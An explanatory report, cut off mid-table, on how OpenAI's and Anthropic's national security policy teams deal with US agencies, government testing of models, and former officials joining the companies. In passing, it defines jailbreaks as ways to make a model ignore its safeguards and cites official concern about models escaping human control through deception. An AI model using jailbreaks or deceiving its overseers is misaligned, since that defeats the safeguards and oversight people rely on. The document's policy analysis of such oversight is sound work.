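# National security policy teams at frontier AI developers: how they work with government and what this means for oversight

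## What these teams are and whom they deal with

A national security policy team is a group at an AI company that sets its positions on security questions and manages its relations with defence, intelligence and other security officials. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a team of that name in Washington, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, employs people to do the same work. Other staff build and test the models, while the policy staff work out with officials which models government experts may examine, on what terms, and what happens to the findings. These talks matter a lot in the United States because federal officials see unreleased models mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies.

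### Frontier developers and the security problem

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A 2025 California law, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53* (2025), tries to define the term more precisely. It counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. One model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a report at release applies model by model, so a developer may not have to publish one for a record-setting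 model trained with fewer operations. Capability is the better guide until the threshold is updated. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

Governments worry first about what people could do with such a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contained an early official list of dangers. It covered large general-purpose models that could make it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically across many targets, or escape human control through deception. The California law has a similar list and sets a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

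The other worry is theft. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a foreign intelligence service that copied the file could run the model as it pleased. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applied a five-level scale of protection from the research organisation RAND. No company then met level three, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or its own disloyal staff. Belfield expected that companies might need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach the top levels, which are meant to withstand attacks by states. This 2024 assessment is a poor guide to security today, but it shows why a company might want close contact with the same agencies that want to examine its models.

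Safeguards are measures to stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests, such as training it to refuse them and filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, sometimes with just a cleverly worded request. Executive Order 14110 covered dangerous models even if they had safeguards, which made sense because jailbreaks can defeat safeguards. In pre-release testing, government or outside experts examine a model before the developer makes it widely available. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its flaws. Pre-release testing matters most before a security-relevant release, meaning the release of a model whose abilities, for example in hacking or biology, could affect national security.

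### Five kinds of work inside the company

OpenAI's job adverts distinguish five kinds of work that outsiders often confuse: national security policy, government sales, lobbying, internal safety testing and corporate security. The adverts cover only one company, and they describe what it wants from its staff, which is weaker evidence than a record of what staff did.

National security policy work is mainly managing relationships. OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* advertises a post on the policy team whose holder will "own the political, policy, and institutional relationships" with government around the testing of models' hacking abilities. Technical staff will "often own" the design, running and interpretation of the tests. The policy lead works with them to settle the tests' scope, the testers' access, the timetable and how findings are communicated. These apparently administrative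 decisions do much to determine what a government tester can learn.

Government sales means getting agencies to use the models. At OpenAI, a separate unit called OpenAI for Government does this, supplying defence, intelligence and civilian agencies with products such as ChatGPT Gov. According to OpenAI's job advertisement for a head of "government cyber integration" in that unit, the unit is responsible for delivery to government, while Legal, product policy and Global Affairs (the department that houses the national security policy team) retain responsibility for judgments on policy and government relations.

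Security policy work is closely related to lobbying in the ordinary sense of trying to persuade legislators and their staff about bills. In 2024, OpenAI advertised a job dealing with the national security community, in a team that builds relationships with both officials and lawmakers. A person who briefs an intelligence agency on a model's abilities may therefore also tell a Senate office what the company thinks of a draft law, or work alongside someone who does.

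Internal safety testing is technical work in which researchers measure what a model can do before release and try to reduce the dangers they find. Corporate security protects the company's networks, buildings, customer data and model weights. The word "security" causes a lot of confusion, since a company can guard its weights well and still release a model that helps hackers.

The departments' work overlaps in practice, as OpenAI's post in government cyber integration shows. The post belongs to the sales unit, but its holder also advises on and supports sensitive testing work with the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and other government evaluators, and turns test findings into recommendations on safeguards and deployment. OpenAI calls it a "matrix leadership role", which means that the holder coordinates teams without managing them. Such a post is useful because somebody has to keep the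 departments from contradicting each other in front of officials, but it also means that one employee deals with agencies both when they assess models and when they consider buying them.

### The government side of the table

No single US agency supervises frontier developers. Several bodies deal with them, each with a different kind of power.

| Body | Main role | Power over a frontier developer |
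|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) | Runs the armed forces and buys AI models | Awards and ends contracts, negotiates terms of use, and can declare a supplier a supply chain risk, which limits government and contractor use of its products |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Breaks codes and collects signals intelligence, as part of the Pentagon | Decides which models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability |
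| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Runs export controls | Can forbid a company to let a named technology reach foreign persons without a licence |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Tests AI models | None to compel or block; it tests under voluntary agreements |
| National Cyber Director | Advises the president and coordinates cyber policy across agencies | No direct power; influences what other agencies do |
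| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies | No direct power; influences priorities and advises the president |
| Congress | Makes laws and sets budgets | Can impose binding duties, summon witnesses and demand documents |

The Pentagon's leverage ordinarily comes from being a large customer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The NSA's role in judging models is newer and comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also bars using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models, so in practice Congress would have to create any general licensing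 system.

The companies' policy staff meet most openly with CAISI, which has changed its name twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", which Justin Hendrix (2026) discussed in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. The name CAISI is still in use, even on NIST's own page.

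CAISI has a mixed mandate. It leads unclassified tests for demonstrable dangers, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the named examples. Loss of human control, which was on the 2023 list, is not among them. CAISI is also industry's main point of contact in government, and NIST tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same small organisation therefore tests the companies' products and defends their interests abroad. This does not necessarily compromise its tests, but it does mean that CAISI is not a regulator.

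The Director of National Intelligence took on a more visible role in October 2026, when President Trump chose Jay Clayton, who holds the post, to lead a White House task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, co-leads it (Brendan Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The group adopted its charter later that month (Ashley Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Outside the United States, the companies' most important testing partner is the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that also examines models by agreement.

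In this arrangement, agencies' power over developers is badly matched to their knowledge of the models. CAISI can study a model closely but cannot hold back its release. The Pentagon and the export control office can seriously harm a company, but their tools were meant for dealing with untrustworthy suppliers and sensitive exports, not for judging whether a model is safe to release.

### History, 2023 to 2025

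According to Belfield, before 2023 governments usually learned of a new model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments at the White House to let outside experts test their models before release, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks. That October, Executive Order 14110 made some of these commitments mandatory for developers of the largest models. Belfield sorted the period's requirements into four groups. Companies had to notify government before a frontier training run, describe their physical and cyber security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and hand over safety test results.

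The AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. A month later, Belfield described a possible future in which notification grew into compulsory risk assessment and then official approval. Federal policy moved away from this in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and so ended the duty to report. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order among the "overreaching and harmful" policies that Trump removed on returning to office. The testing agreements survived, and Axios reported in 2026 that they were still running on renegotiated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). In September 2026 technology executives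 returned to the White House to sign another voluntary framework, this time for regulating themselves, according to Aaron Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Oversight and the four questions

"Oversight" here means that someone outside the company can see a decision, question it and stop it. This is stricter than common usage, which covers anything from a friendly briefing to a court order. Many arrangements meet only part of this definition.

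METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models, carried out a review at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff saw confidential evidence and discussed it with Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR kept the right to tell readers about the removal. The public therefore got the conclusions without most of the support for them, and nobody in the process could stop anything.

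The California law goes a little further by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of material they removed. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. California can penalise companies that break these rules, but the rules don't give it the power to approve or refuse a model's release.

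Six episodes from 2025 and 2026 show how much oversight exists in practice. They concern military contracts, a restricted model release, an unpublished testing framework, an export control order, a draft law and a set of findings in cryptography. Four questions apply to each:

1. What did the company do?
2. What did government obtain?
3. What could the public see?
4. Who could overrule whom?

The first is hard to establish because public documents often name only "the company" and don't show what the policy team did. The second covers access to models, test results and promises about use. Officials may receive any of these without the public hearing of it, which is the reason for the third. The fourth applies to both sides, since an agency may be able to block a release and a company may be able to refuse an agency's terms. Sometimes neither knows who would prevail until they are in a dispute.

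## How OpenAI and Anthropic organise the work

Job advertisements are the main public evidence of how these teams work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and staff biographies and company announcements fill some of the gaps. An advert sets out the duties, lists the colleagues a new employee will deal with and usually gives the reporting line. But it doesn't show whether the company filled the post, or whether the person hired ended up with those duties. Both companies reorganised their policy staff during 2026, so some of these documents may be out of date.

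### The security policy team at OpenAI

Sasha Baker leads the National Security Policy team within OpenAI's Global Affairs department. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*, gave Baker's title as Head of National Security Policy on 22 September 2026, as did OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the notice for a company event on cyber resilience the next day. Baker's public work covers both American cooperation with China on AI, the subject of Capelouto's article, and cybersecurity, where Baker signed an action plan setting out how OpenAI would widen access to defensive tools.

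Three adverts describe posts that report directly to the head of the team. The most specialised is the cyber evaluation lead, who manages relations with government testers. OpenAI advertised this post "in response to recent government actions" on national security testing and classified benchmarking. That wording fits Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, although the advert does not cite the order. OpenAI wants someone with a background in cyber operations, security research or AI evaluation, and discourages national security generalists. It also looks for a TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top secret material and to intelligence that agencies keep in restricted compartments. The cyber evaluation lead works closely with a "National Security Risk Mitigation Lead", who covers risks other than hacking.

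OpenAI's *Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy, Global Affairs* (2026), dated 2 June, describes a broader post. The adviser covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, autonomous agents, the automation of AI research and the thresholds at which a risk should trigger action. Much of the job is liaison. The adviser connects the policy team with OpenAI's Safety Systems, Alignment and Preparedness groups, the last of which assesses severe risks from new models. The adviser also deals with national AI institutes, independent evaluators and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The core requirement is standing among AI safety researchers, while national security experience is only "a significant plus". OpenAI may have felt that the team already had enough former officials and too few people whom safety researchers trusted.

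The remaining post, OpenAI's *National Security Lead, State and Local Government, Global Affairs*, is for a representative to state and city officials in homeland security, emergency management, policing and election security. The holder briefs them on AI-enabled cyberattacks, election deception and biological threats, and looks for ways they could use AI themselves. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI hired Thomas MacLellan, who had worked at several cybersecurity companies, to lead its state cyber defence policy. The article places his job in Global Affairs but doesn't say whom he reports to, so he may have filled the advertised post or a separate one.

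All three adverts are for individual contributors, meaning senior staff who manage nobody. They suggest a flat team in which experienced specialists each handle one set of relationships and report to Baker. OpenAI's adverts don't give the team's size.

### OpenAI's other units

OpenAI for Government, the sales unit, has its own leadership. Joseph Larson is vice president and head of government, according to a biography from the think tank CSIS, and has managed the company's public sector partnerships since July 2025, according to the awards site Wash100. Neither profile names Larson's superior. In the same unit, Katrina Mulligan leads national security work, and Felipe Millon is head of "Government Go to Market", which means getting products to customers. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) listed Millon as a speaker at a webinar for government teams on pricing, training and onboarding.

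The place of federal affairs, the work of dealing with Congress and the administration on legislation, is less clear. Curi describes Chris Lehane as OpenAI's top lobbyist and credits him with the company's strategy of persuading large states to adopt similar AI laws. The three security adverts mention a State and Local Government team that works alongside the security staff, but they don't mention a federal counterpart or who it reports to. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the people who lobby Senate committees and the people who arrange government tests report to the same manager.

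Strategic Futures, the newest of the units, sits outside Global Affairs and reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, joined on 6 July 2026 to lead it. Ball set out its remit in a Hyperdimensional newsletter post, *That Untravell'd World*. The team deals with catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems), the labour market, and relations between frontier developers, governments and society. It works on legislative proposals and on "internal governance", the rules and procedures by which OpenAI controls itself. Ball took the job partly because he believed that frontier developers will shape, and may sometimes make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI.

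This remit overlaps with Baker's, because catastrophic risk includes the hacking and biological dangers that the security team handles, and that team also routinely deals with the federal government. Ball expected to work closely with the national security and Global Affairs teams, as well as with Preparedness, the lawyers, technical staff and senior executives. Neither Ball's post nor the adverts explain whose view prevails if Strategic Futures and the security team disagree about a bill or a testing agreement.

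The team's early output was more theoretical than its remit. Its first blog post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), discussed the concentration of power. Ball wrote that governments have always needed soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. A state that could replace soldiers with autonomous systems and collect its revenue from data centres would need that cooperation much less. Ball proposed principles that include narrow collective action against a small class of serious risks, and a way to trace high-stakes actions by AI systems to a responsible person or organisation. The argument applies to OpenAI's own customers, since the company supplies the military.

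The blog carries a notice that its posts express their authors' views and not necessarily the company's. Ball also negotiated independence for the newsletter, so nobody at OpenAI approves the text in advance, except on matters such as lawsuits and unreleased products. Kwon welcomed the prospect of disagreement, saying in a statement to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* that Ball would "pressure-test and shape our thinking". This freedom to disagree in public is unusual for a policy executive and gives outsiders a limited view of the company's debates, but it gives Ball no power to stop anything the company does.

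Sarah Yager became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*. Yager had suspected that the job was a branding exercise but took it after talking to employees. At a conference in October, Yager described bringing in international experts to enter prompts about very high-stakes situations. Engineers then adjusted the models in light of the answers, aiming for appropriate responses on the laws of war. By Yager's own account, then, someone outside the research teams got a model changed, which the adverts only promise. Forlini does not report whom Yager answers to. In November OpenAI also added Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, who will advise on military modernisation and, according to OpenAI's announcement, work with senior leadership.

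### Anthropic's team

Tarun Chhabra heads national security policy at Anthropic. A US congressional commission on China listed Chhabra in that role in February 2026 (USCC, *Tarun Chhabra Bio*, 2026), and so did a conference biography from the summer (Aspen Security Forum, *Tarun Chhabra*).

In an advert that was online in January 2026, Anthropic sought a manager to share the leadership of its national security policy team with the team's head. The head keeps external engagements, strategic positioning and final decisions. The manager runs everything else, including hiring, performance reviews and weekly planning, drafts briefings in the head's name, and can stand in for the head at internal meetings. OpenAI's adverts don't mention a similar role. Anthropic's team probably has more than a handful of people if it needs a full-time manager, though its adverts don't give a number either.

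The policy leads rank below the manager. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead* (2026), posted in March, describes a generalist who designs and argues for policy proposals and helps shape the company's own rules on security risks from its products. Anthropic asked for at least ten years of experience in national security and a TS/SCI clearance, either current or held within the past two years.

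Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber*, which was online in May 2026, describes the specialist counterpart. The cyber lead is Anthropic's main representative on cyber policy to the federal government and Congress, and the everyday contact for senior officials, the agencies that protect sectors such as energy, and allied governments. The lead also works with two technical groups, the Frontier Red Team, which studies what the newest models could do in dangerous hands, and Safeguards, which builds the defences against misuse. In March 2026, Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team into a new research organisation, the Anthropic Institute, under the co-founder Jack Clark, so the cyber lead depends on researchers in a different part of the company.

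Two senior appointments changed the management above Chhabra. Sarah Heck took over public policy from Clark in March, when Anthropic was planning to triple the size of that department and open a permanent Washington office. In August the company created the post of chief global affairs officer for Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. According to Anthropic's announcement, he leads policy, international engagement and government relationships worldwide. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026).

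National security policy falls within that description, so Chhabra presumably works under Cuéllar, either directly or through Heck, though neither the announcement nor Dastin's article states this. The appointment makes one named executive, a step below Anthropic's president, responsible for the company's dealings with every government.

The table lists the people whom public pages or news reports named as holding these posts, with the date of the latest evidence. Any of them could have left their post by December 2026.

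| Post | Holder | Reports to | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Head of National Security Policy | Sasha Baker | Not established | September 2026 |
| OpenAI, vice president and head of government | Joseph Larson | Not established | 2026 |
| OpenAI for Government, national security lead | Katrina Mulligan | Not established | July 2026 |
| OpenAI, head of Strategic Futures | Dean Ball | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer | August 2026 |
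| Anthropic, head of national security policy | Tarun Chhabra | Not established | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, head of public policy | Sarah Heck | Not established | March 2026 |
| Anthropic, chief global affairs officer | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Daniela Amodei, president | August 2026 |

### Distance from sales

OpenAI used to combine security policy and government business in one job. Katrina Mulligan led "national security policy and partnerships", according to a Sunnylands biography, *Katrina Mulligan*. In 2025, the week OpenAI for Government began, an interview in FedScoop's *Inside OpenAI’s growing business with the federal government* introduced Mulligan as a key driver of the company's federal work. By the summer of 2026 the two functions had separate leaders. Mulligan led national security for the sales unit, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*, and Baker ran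 policy.

Anthropic also has separate leaders for sales and policy. Its advert for a *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)*, covering the Department of War and the intelligence community, describes a job with revenue targets and a sales team with quotas. The policy leads have neither, according to their adverts. But the sales head is expected to work closely with policy staff, and the cyber policy lead is expected to work with the public sector "go-to-market" team. The general policy lead has a more direct commercial connection, because Anthropic wants that person's work to support the adoption of AI by American and allied defence and intelligence services, and an agency that adopts Claude becomes a customer even if the reason for helping it was policy. The lead's duties include promoting "model testing and deployment for national security".

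OpenAI's policy jobs include similar duties, described in milder language. The technical adviser develops strategies for "responsible national security adoption", and the state and local lead looks for beneficial uses of AI in public agencies. The overlap is greatest in the job of head of government cyber integration, which is in the sales unit. The person in this job advises on tests by the NSA and others, chairs a regular meeting of all the teams involved in government cyber work, and keeps a running list of government programmes, customer commitments and pending decisions. Topics for discussion include "ZDR/Eyes-Off tradeoffs". ZDR stands for zero data retention, under which the company keeps no record of what a customer types, and "eyes-off" terms keep its staff from reading the material. Agencies with secrets have good reason to want such terms, but the terms also make it harder for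 OpenAI to notice misuse.

Pay gives a rough idea of how the companies value these jobs. OpenAI offers $401,000 to $445,000 for the cyber integration post in the sales unit and $252,000 to $342,000 for the cyber evaluation lead on the policy team, both with equity. Anthropic offers $295,000 to $345,000 for either of its policy lead posts. Equity gives even a policy employee with no sales target a personal interest in the company's growth, which government contracts contribute to.

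Having separate leaders for policy and sales is better than having one person do both jobs. An employee who must meet a revenue target has a reason to avoid giving an agency bad news about a model, and the policy staff at both companies don't face that pressure. The separation is less effective if one executive supervises both teams, because that executive can settle a conflict in favour of the sale without anyone outside the company hearing of it. Neither company's job adverts include a rule against this, or against the same employee discussing a test and a purchase with the same agency.

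### Closeness to technical testing

Neither policy team runs the tests. At OpenAI, "Research and Safety" are responsible for measuring what a model can do and reducing its risks. The cyber evaluation lead turns their priorities into arrangements with government and makes sure that promises to officials "reflect sound technical judgment". The technical adviser is another link and must know enough to reason about evaluations and safeguards, but does not need to be a researcher.

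Anthropic emphasises using research in public arguments. Its cyber lead turns work on cyber threats by the Frontier Red Team and Safeguards into policy proposals, briefings and publications. The duties also include joint testing with outside defenders, intelligence sharing and the defensive use of models. Anthropic wants the same person to have a record of effective advocacy with congressional committees. The employee who can explain to a committee what Claude can do to a computer network is therefore well informed but has an interest in what lawmakers decide, because the same employee argues for the company's preferred cyber policy.

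Judging by the job adverts, OpenAI's team appears closer to government testing, because it has a post solely for that work. Part of this difference comes from timing. Anthropic's cyber advert was online before the June order, and OpenAI's evaluation post followed new federal instructions on testing, so Anthropic could have added a similar post since. The adverts are better evidence that both companies treat government testing as partly diplomatic work than that OpenAI's team is closer to it.

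### Say over releases

No job advert from either company gives the policy team a vote on whether to release a model. OpenAI's cyber evaluation lead ensures that findings "inform" safeguards, research priorities and preparedness decisions, which is much less than making those decisions. The wording for Anthropic's cyber lead is stronger. That person helps to "shape" the company's policies on hacking misuse and on the disclosure of software flaws, including its commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules on the precautions it must take as models become more dangerous. Influence over the rules can matter more than a say in a single case, because the rules determine which cases cause trouble.

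The companies' published safety frameworks give the head of national security policy no reserved role in the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The head of national security policy could still have a lot of influence in practice, for example after promising an agency two more weeks of testing, but outsiders cannot measure it.

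OpenAI has published a little more about how it chooses its government partnerships. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles in July. Employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships helped draw them up, and the company brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to guide the process and give independent advice. The principles rule out some uses, such as mass domestic surveillance, and allow the company to narrow, suspend or end a partnership that goes wrong.

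OpenAI promises in the principles to use "a set process" for applying them to proposed national security and law enforcement work. The process produces recommendations, which are meant to build up like case law. But the document does not identify who makes the recommendations, who accepts or rejects them, or whether the national security policy team takes part. OpenAI also undertakes to share the precedents with "the company", subject to legal and security limits. Only employees could therefore check whether similar cases are treated alike, whereas courts publish their judgments so that anyone can. The process covers who may use a model and for what, not whether the model is safe to release at all.

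### A worked example: a model that can hack

Suppose a company's researchers discover that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks without help. The table shows how the duties in the job adverts and the 2025 safety frameworks would apply to this case.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the hacking ability | Documented: Research and Safety | Partly documented: the Frontier Red Team and Safeguards research cyber threats, but the adverts do not assign the release tests |
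| Alert the policy team | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tell government | Partly documented: the cyber evaluation lead manages the relationship. Who makes first contact, and how soon, is unknown | Partly documented: the cyber lead is the everyday contact for senior officials. The timing is unknown |
| Agree terms for a government test | Documented: the cyber evaluation lead with Safety Systems and Security | Partly documented: policy leads support joint testing. Who agrees the terms is unknown |
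| Decide on release | Documented for 2025: the chief executive or a delegate | Documented for 2025: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Hear an objection from the policy team | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tell the public what government found | Unknown | Unknown |

At the second step, researchers can't alert an agency through the policy team until somebody tells that team, and no job advert mentions a deadline or test score that would require anyone to do so. At OpenAI, the head of government cyber integration could bring the departments together and pass a disputed question to senior management. That person is also supposed to get unresolved disagreements into writing before they delay the work. Such a record would later be useful to an investigator who had the power to ask for it.

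OpenAI has a different problem with government contact, because its cyber evaluation lead and its head of government cyber integration both have good reason to contact agencies. The policy team might describe the model to an agency as a danger while the sales unit describes it as a tool for defenders, and both descriptions could be accurate.

Secrecy could complicate the release decision. If an agency tests the model against a classified benchmark, only people with the right clearance and a need to know can see the full results. The policy staff who arranged the test may qualify while some of the researchers responsible for safeguards do not. Those researchers might receive only a summary, or a request to block certain behaviour, without the evidence behind it. A policy employee would then have real power over what the decision-makers know, despite having no formal say over the release. The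 job adverts show that both companies want cleared staff, but not how a classified finding reaches the chief executive.

If the head of national security policy thinks the release should wait and the chief executive disagrees, the head can argue or resign. The public documents describe no right to appeal to the board, no duty to tell the agency about the disagreement and no requirement to record the objection. Other company rules, such as whistleblower policies, may partly protect an employee who speaks up, but they would not delay the release.

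### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Much less is known about the four other large American developers, though all of them supply government in some form. Google sells to agencies through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, and Microsoft runs separate cloud services for government, including for classified work. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence and security agencies in November 2024, and xAI launched Grok for Government in July 2025.

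These products show that each company has a route to government customers, but not who sets its positions on security questions, whether those people work separately from the sales staff, or who talks to CAISI or the NSA before a release. It is therefore unclear whether any of the four has a team like Baker's or Chhabra's. Google and Microsoft had large government businesses long before they had frontier models, so their older legal, security or government affairs departments may well handle the same duties under other names.

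## Former officials in company posts and on boards

OpenAI and Anthropic have filled many of their security posts with former government employees. The "revolving door" is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts deal with. Dan Driscoll's case is useful to study closely because he went from running the US Army to advising OpenAI in two months.

### Dan Driscoll's move to OpenAI

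Driscoll became secretary of the Army, its civilian head, in February 2025. He oversaw nearly a million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilians (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*). *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns from post* (Falconer and Lotz, 2026) reported his resignation on 31 August 2026, and his last full day was 2 September. He gave no public reason. ABC News' *Driscoll offers no reason for his exit as Army secretary* (2026) described widely reported tensions with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Army's acting chief of staff had also just ended a drone programme that Driscoll had championed.

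On 2 November OpenAI announced that Driscoll would be its Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization, a new post. He will advise senior leaders and outside partners on how AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity. He will also work with governments, industry and universities on what OpenAI calls "practical modernization initiatives", and explain to the company's teams what security institutions need. He will focus mainly on American allies. OpenAI presents the hire as an extension of Daybreak, its cyber resilience programme, which it has opened to Ukraine. As Army secretary, Driscoll spent part of his time trying to negotiate an end to the war there.

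OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of a chance to "spread the adoption of democratic AI". This aim is commercial as well as political, because an allied government that adopts such AI on OpenAI's advice will probably buy at least some of it from OpenAI.

Reuters did not report Driscoll's start date, pay, projects or manager, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026). It is also unclear whether he will work on OpenAI's February 2026 agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. His duties matter because the law allows him to explain the Army to OpenAI's engineers but not to ask a general to buy OpenAI's software.

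### Other former officials

The table gives each person's most relevant government post and the time between leaving it and joining the company.

| Person | Government post | Company role | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army, until September 2026 | OpenAI, senior counsellor, November 2026 | 2 months |
| Dean Ball | White House science office, until August 2025 | OpenAI, head of Strategic Futures, July 2026 | 11 months |
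| Sasha Baker | Acting under secretary of defense for policy, until 2024 | OpenAI, head of national security policy, in post by September 2026 | Not established |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council technology coordinator, until January 2025 | Anthropic, head of national security policy, in post by July 2025 | 6 months at most |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA, until January 2025 | Anthropic, advisory council, August 2025 | 7 months |
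| Roy Blunt | US senator, until January 2023 | Anthropic, advisory council, August 2025 | 2 years 7 months |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA, until February 2024 | OpenAI, board, June 2024 | 4 months |
| Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser at CAISI | OpenAI, both boards, September 2026 | Not established |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff, until January 2021 | Anthropic, board, February 2026 | 5 years |
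| Richard Fontaine | Senate foreign policy adviser, until 2009 | Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust, June 2025 | About 16 years |

Among the staff, Ball and Chhabra had both worked on technology policy at the White House. The Next Web (2026) credits Ball as a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which set its early approach to the industry. When OpenAI hired him, Axios noted that the company was already better than its competitors at navigating Washington. Chhabra coordinated technology policy for President Biden's National Security Council, and by July 2025 he was speaking for Anthropic on a panel listed in Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). Both therefore know how the White House makes the kind of policy their employers now want to influence.

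Advisers have less responsibility than former officials who hold company posts or board seats. Anthropic set up its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in 2025, and its members include Blunt, a former Republican senator, and Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Such a council gives a company advice and contacts, but its members have no authority over the company's models. Their reputations can also help a young company persuade agencies to trust it with secrets.

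Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, the board can reverse a decision to release a model, so Nakasone, as a director, has more formal power over a release than anyone on Baker's team. Christiano's appointment is unusual because he is an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI and later advised CAISI, the agency that tests OpenAI's models. He sits on the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, and on the nonprofit's safety and security committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). His knowledge of government testing could make him a tougher overseer, but it could also help OpenAI anticipate what the testers will look for.

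Liddell sits on Anthropic's board, and Fontaine is a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Both left the government posts in the table long ago, so any value they have to Anthropic is more likely to come from general experience and old relationships than from recent inside knowledge. Driscoll and Nakasone had the shortest known gaps between government and company roles, and both went to OpenAI, but ten people are too few to show that the two companies have different hiring policies.

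### What the law forbids

American law mostly lets former officials join companies but restricts what they may do for their new employers, especially whom they may contact. The main statute is a criminal law, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code. Congress added stricter limits for senior defence officials in section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for 2018.

Under the one-year rule in section 207, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 207*, a contact is illegal if all of the following are true:

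1. A former senior official knowingly communicates with, or appears before, an employee of their old department.
2. They do so on behalf of someone else, such as a new employer.
3. They intend to influence the employee.
4. They want official action, such as a contract, a licence or a change of policy.

A former official can therefore legally have a friendly lunch with an old colleague, but commits a crime by using it to ask for a contract for the new employer. Other rules apply to particular contracts and foreign governments. The dates in the table assume that Driscoll's service ended in early September 2026.

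| Rule | What it forbids | Length | End date for Driscoll |
|---|---|---|---|
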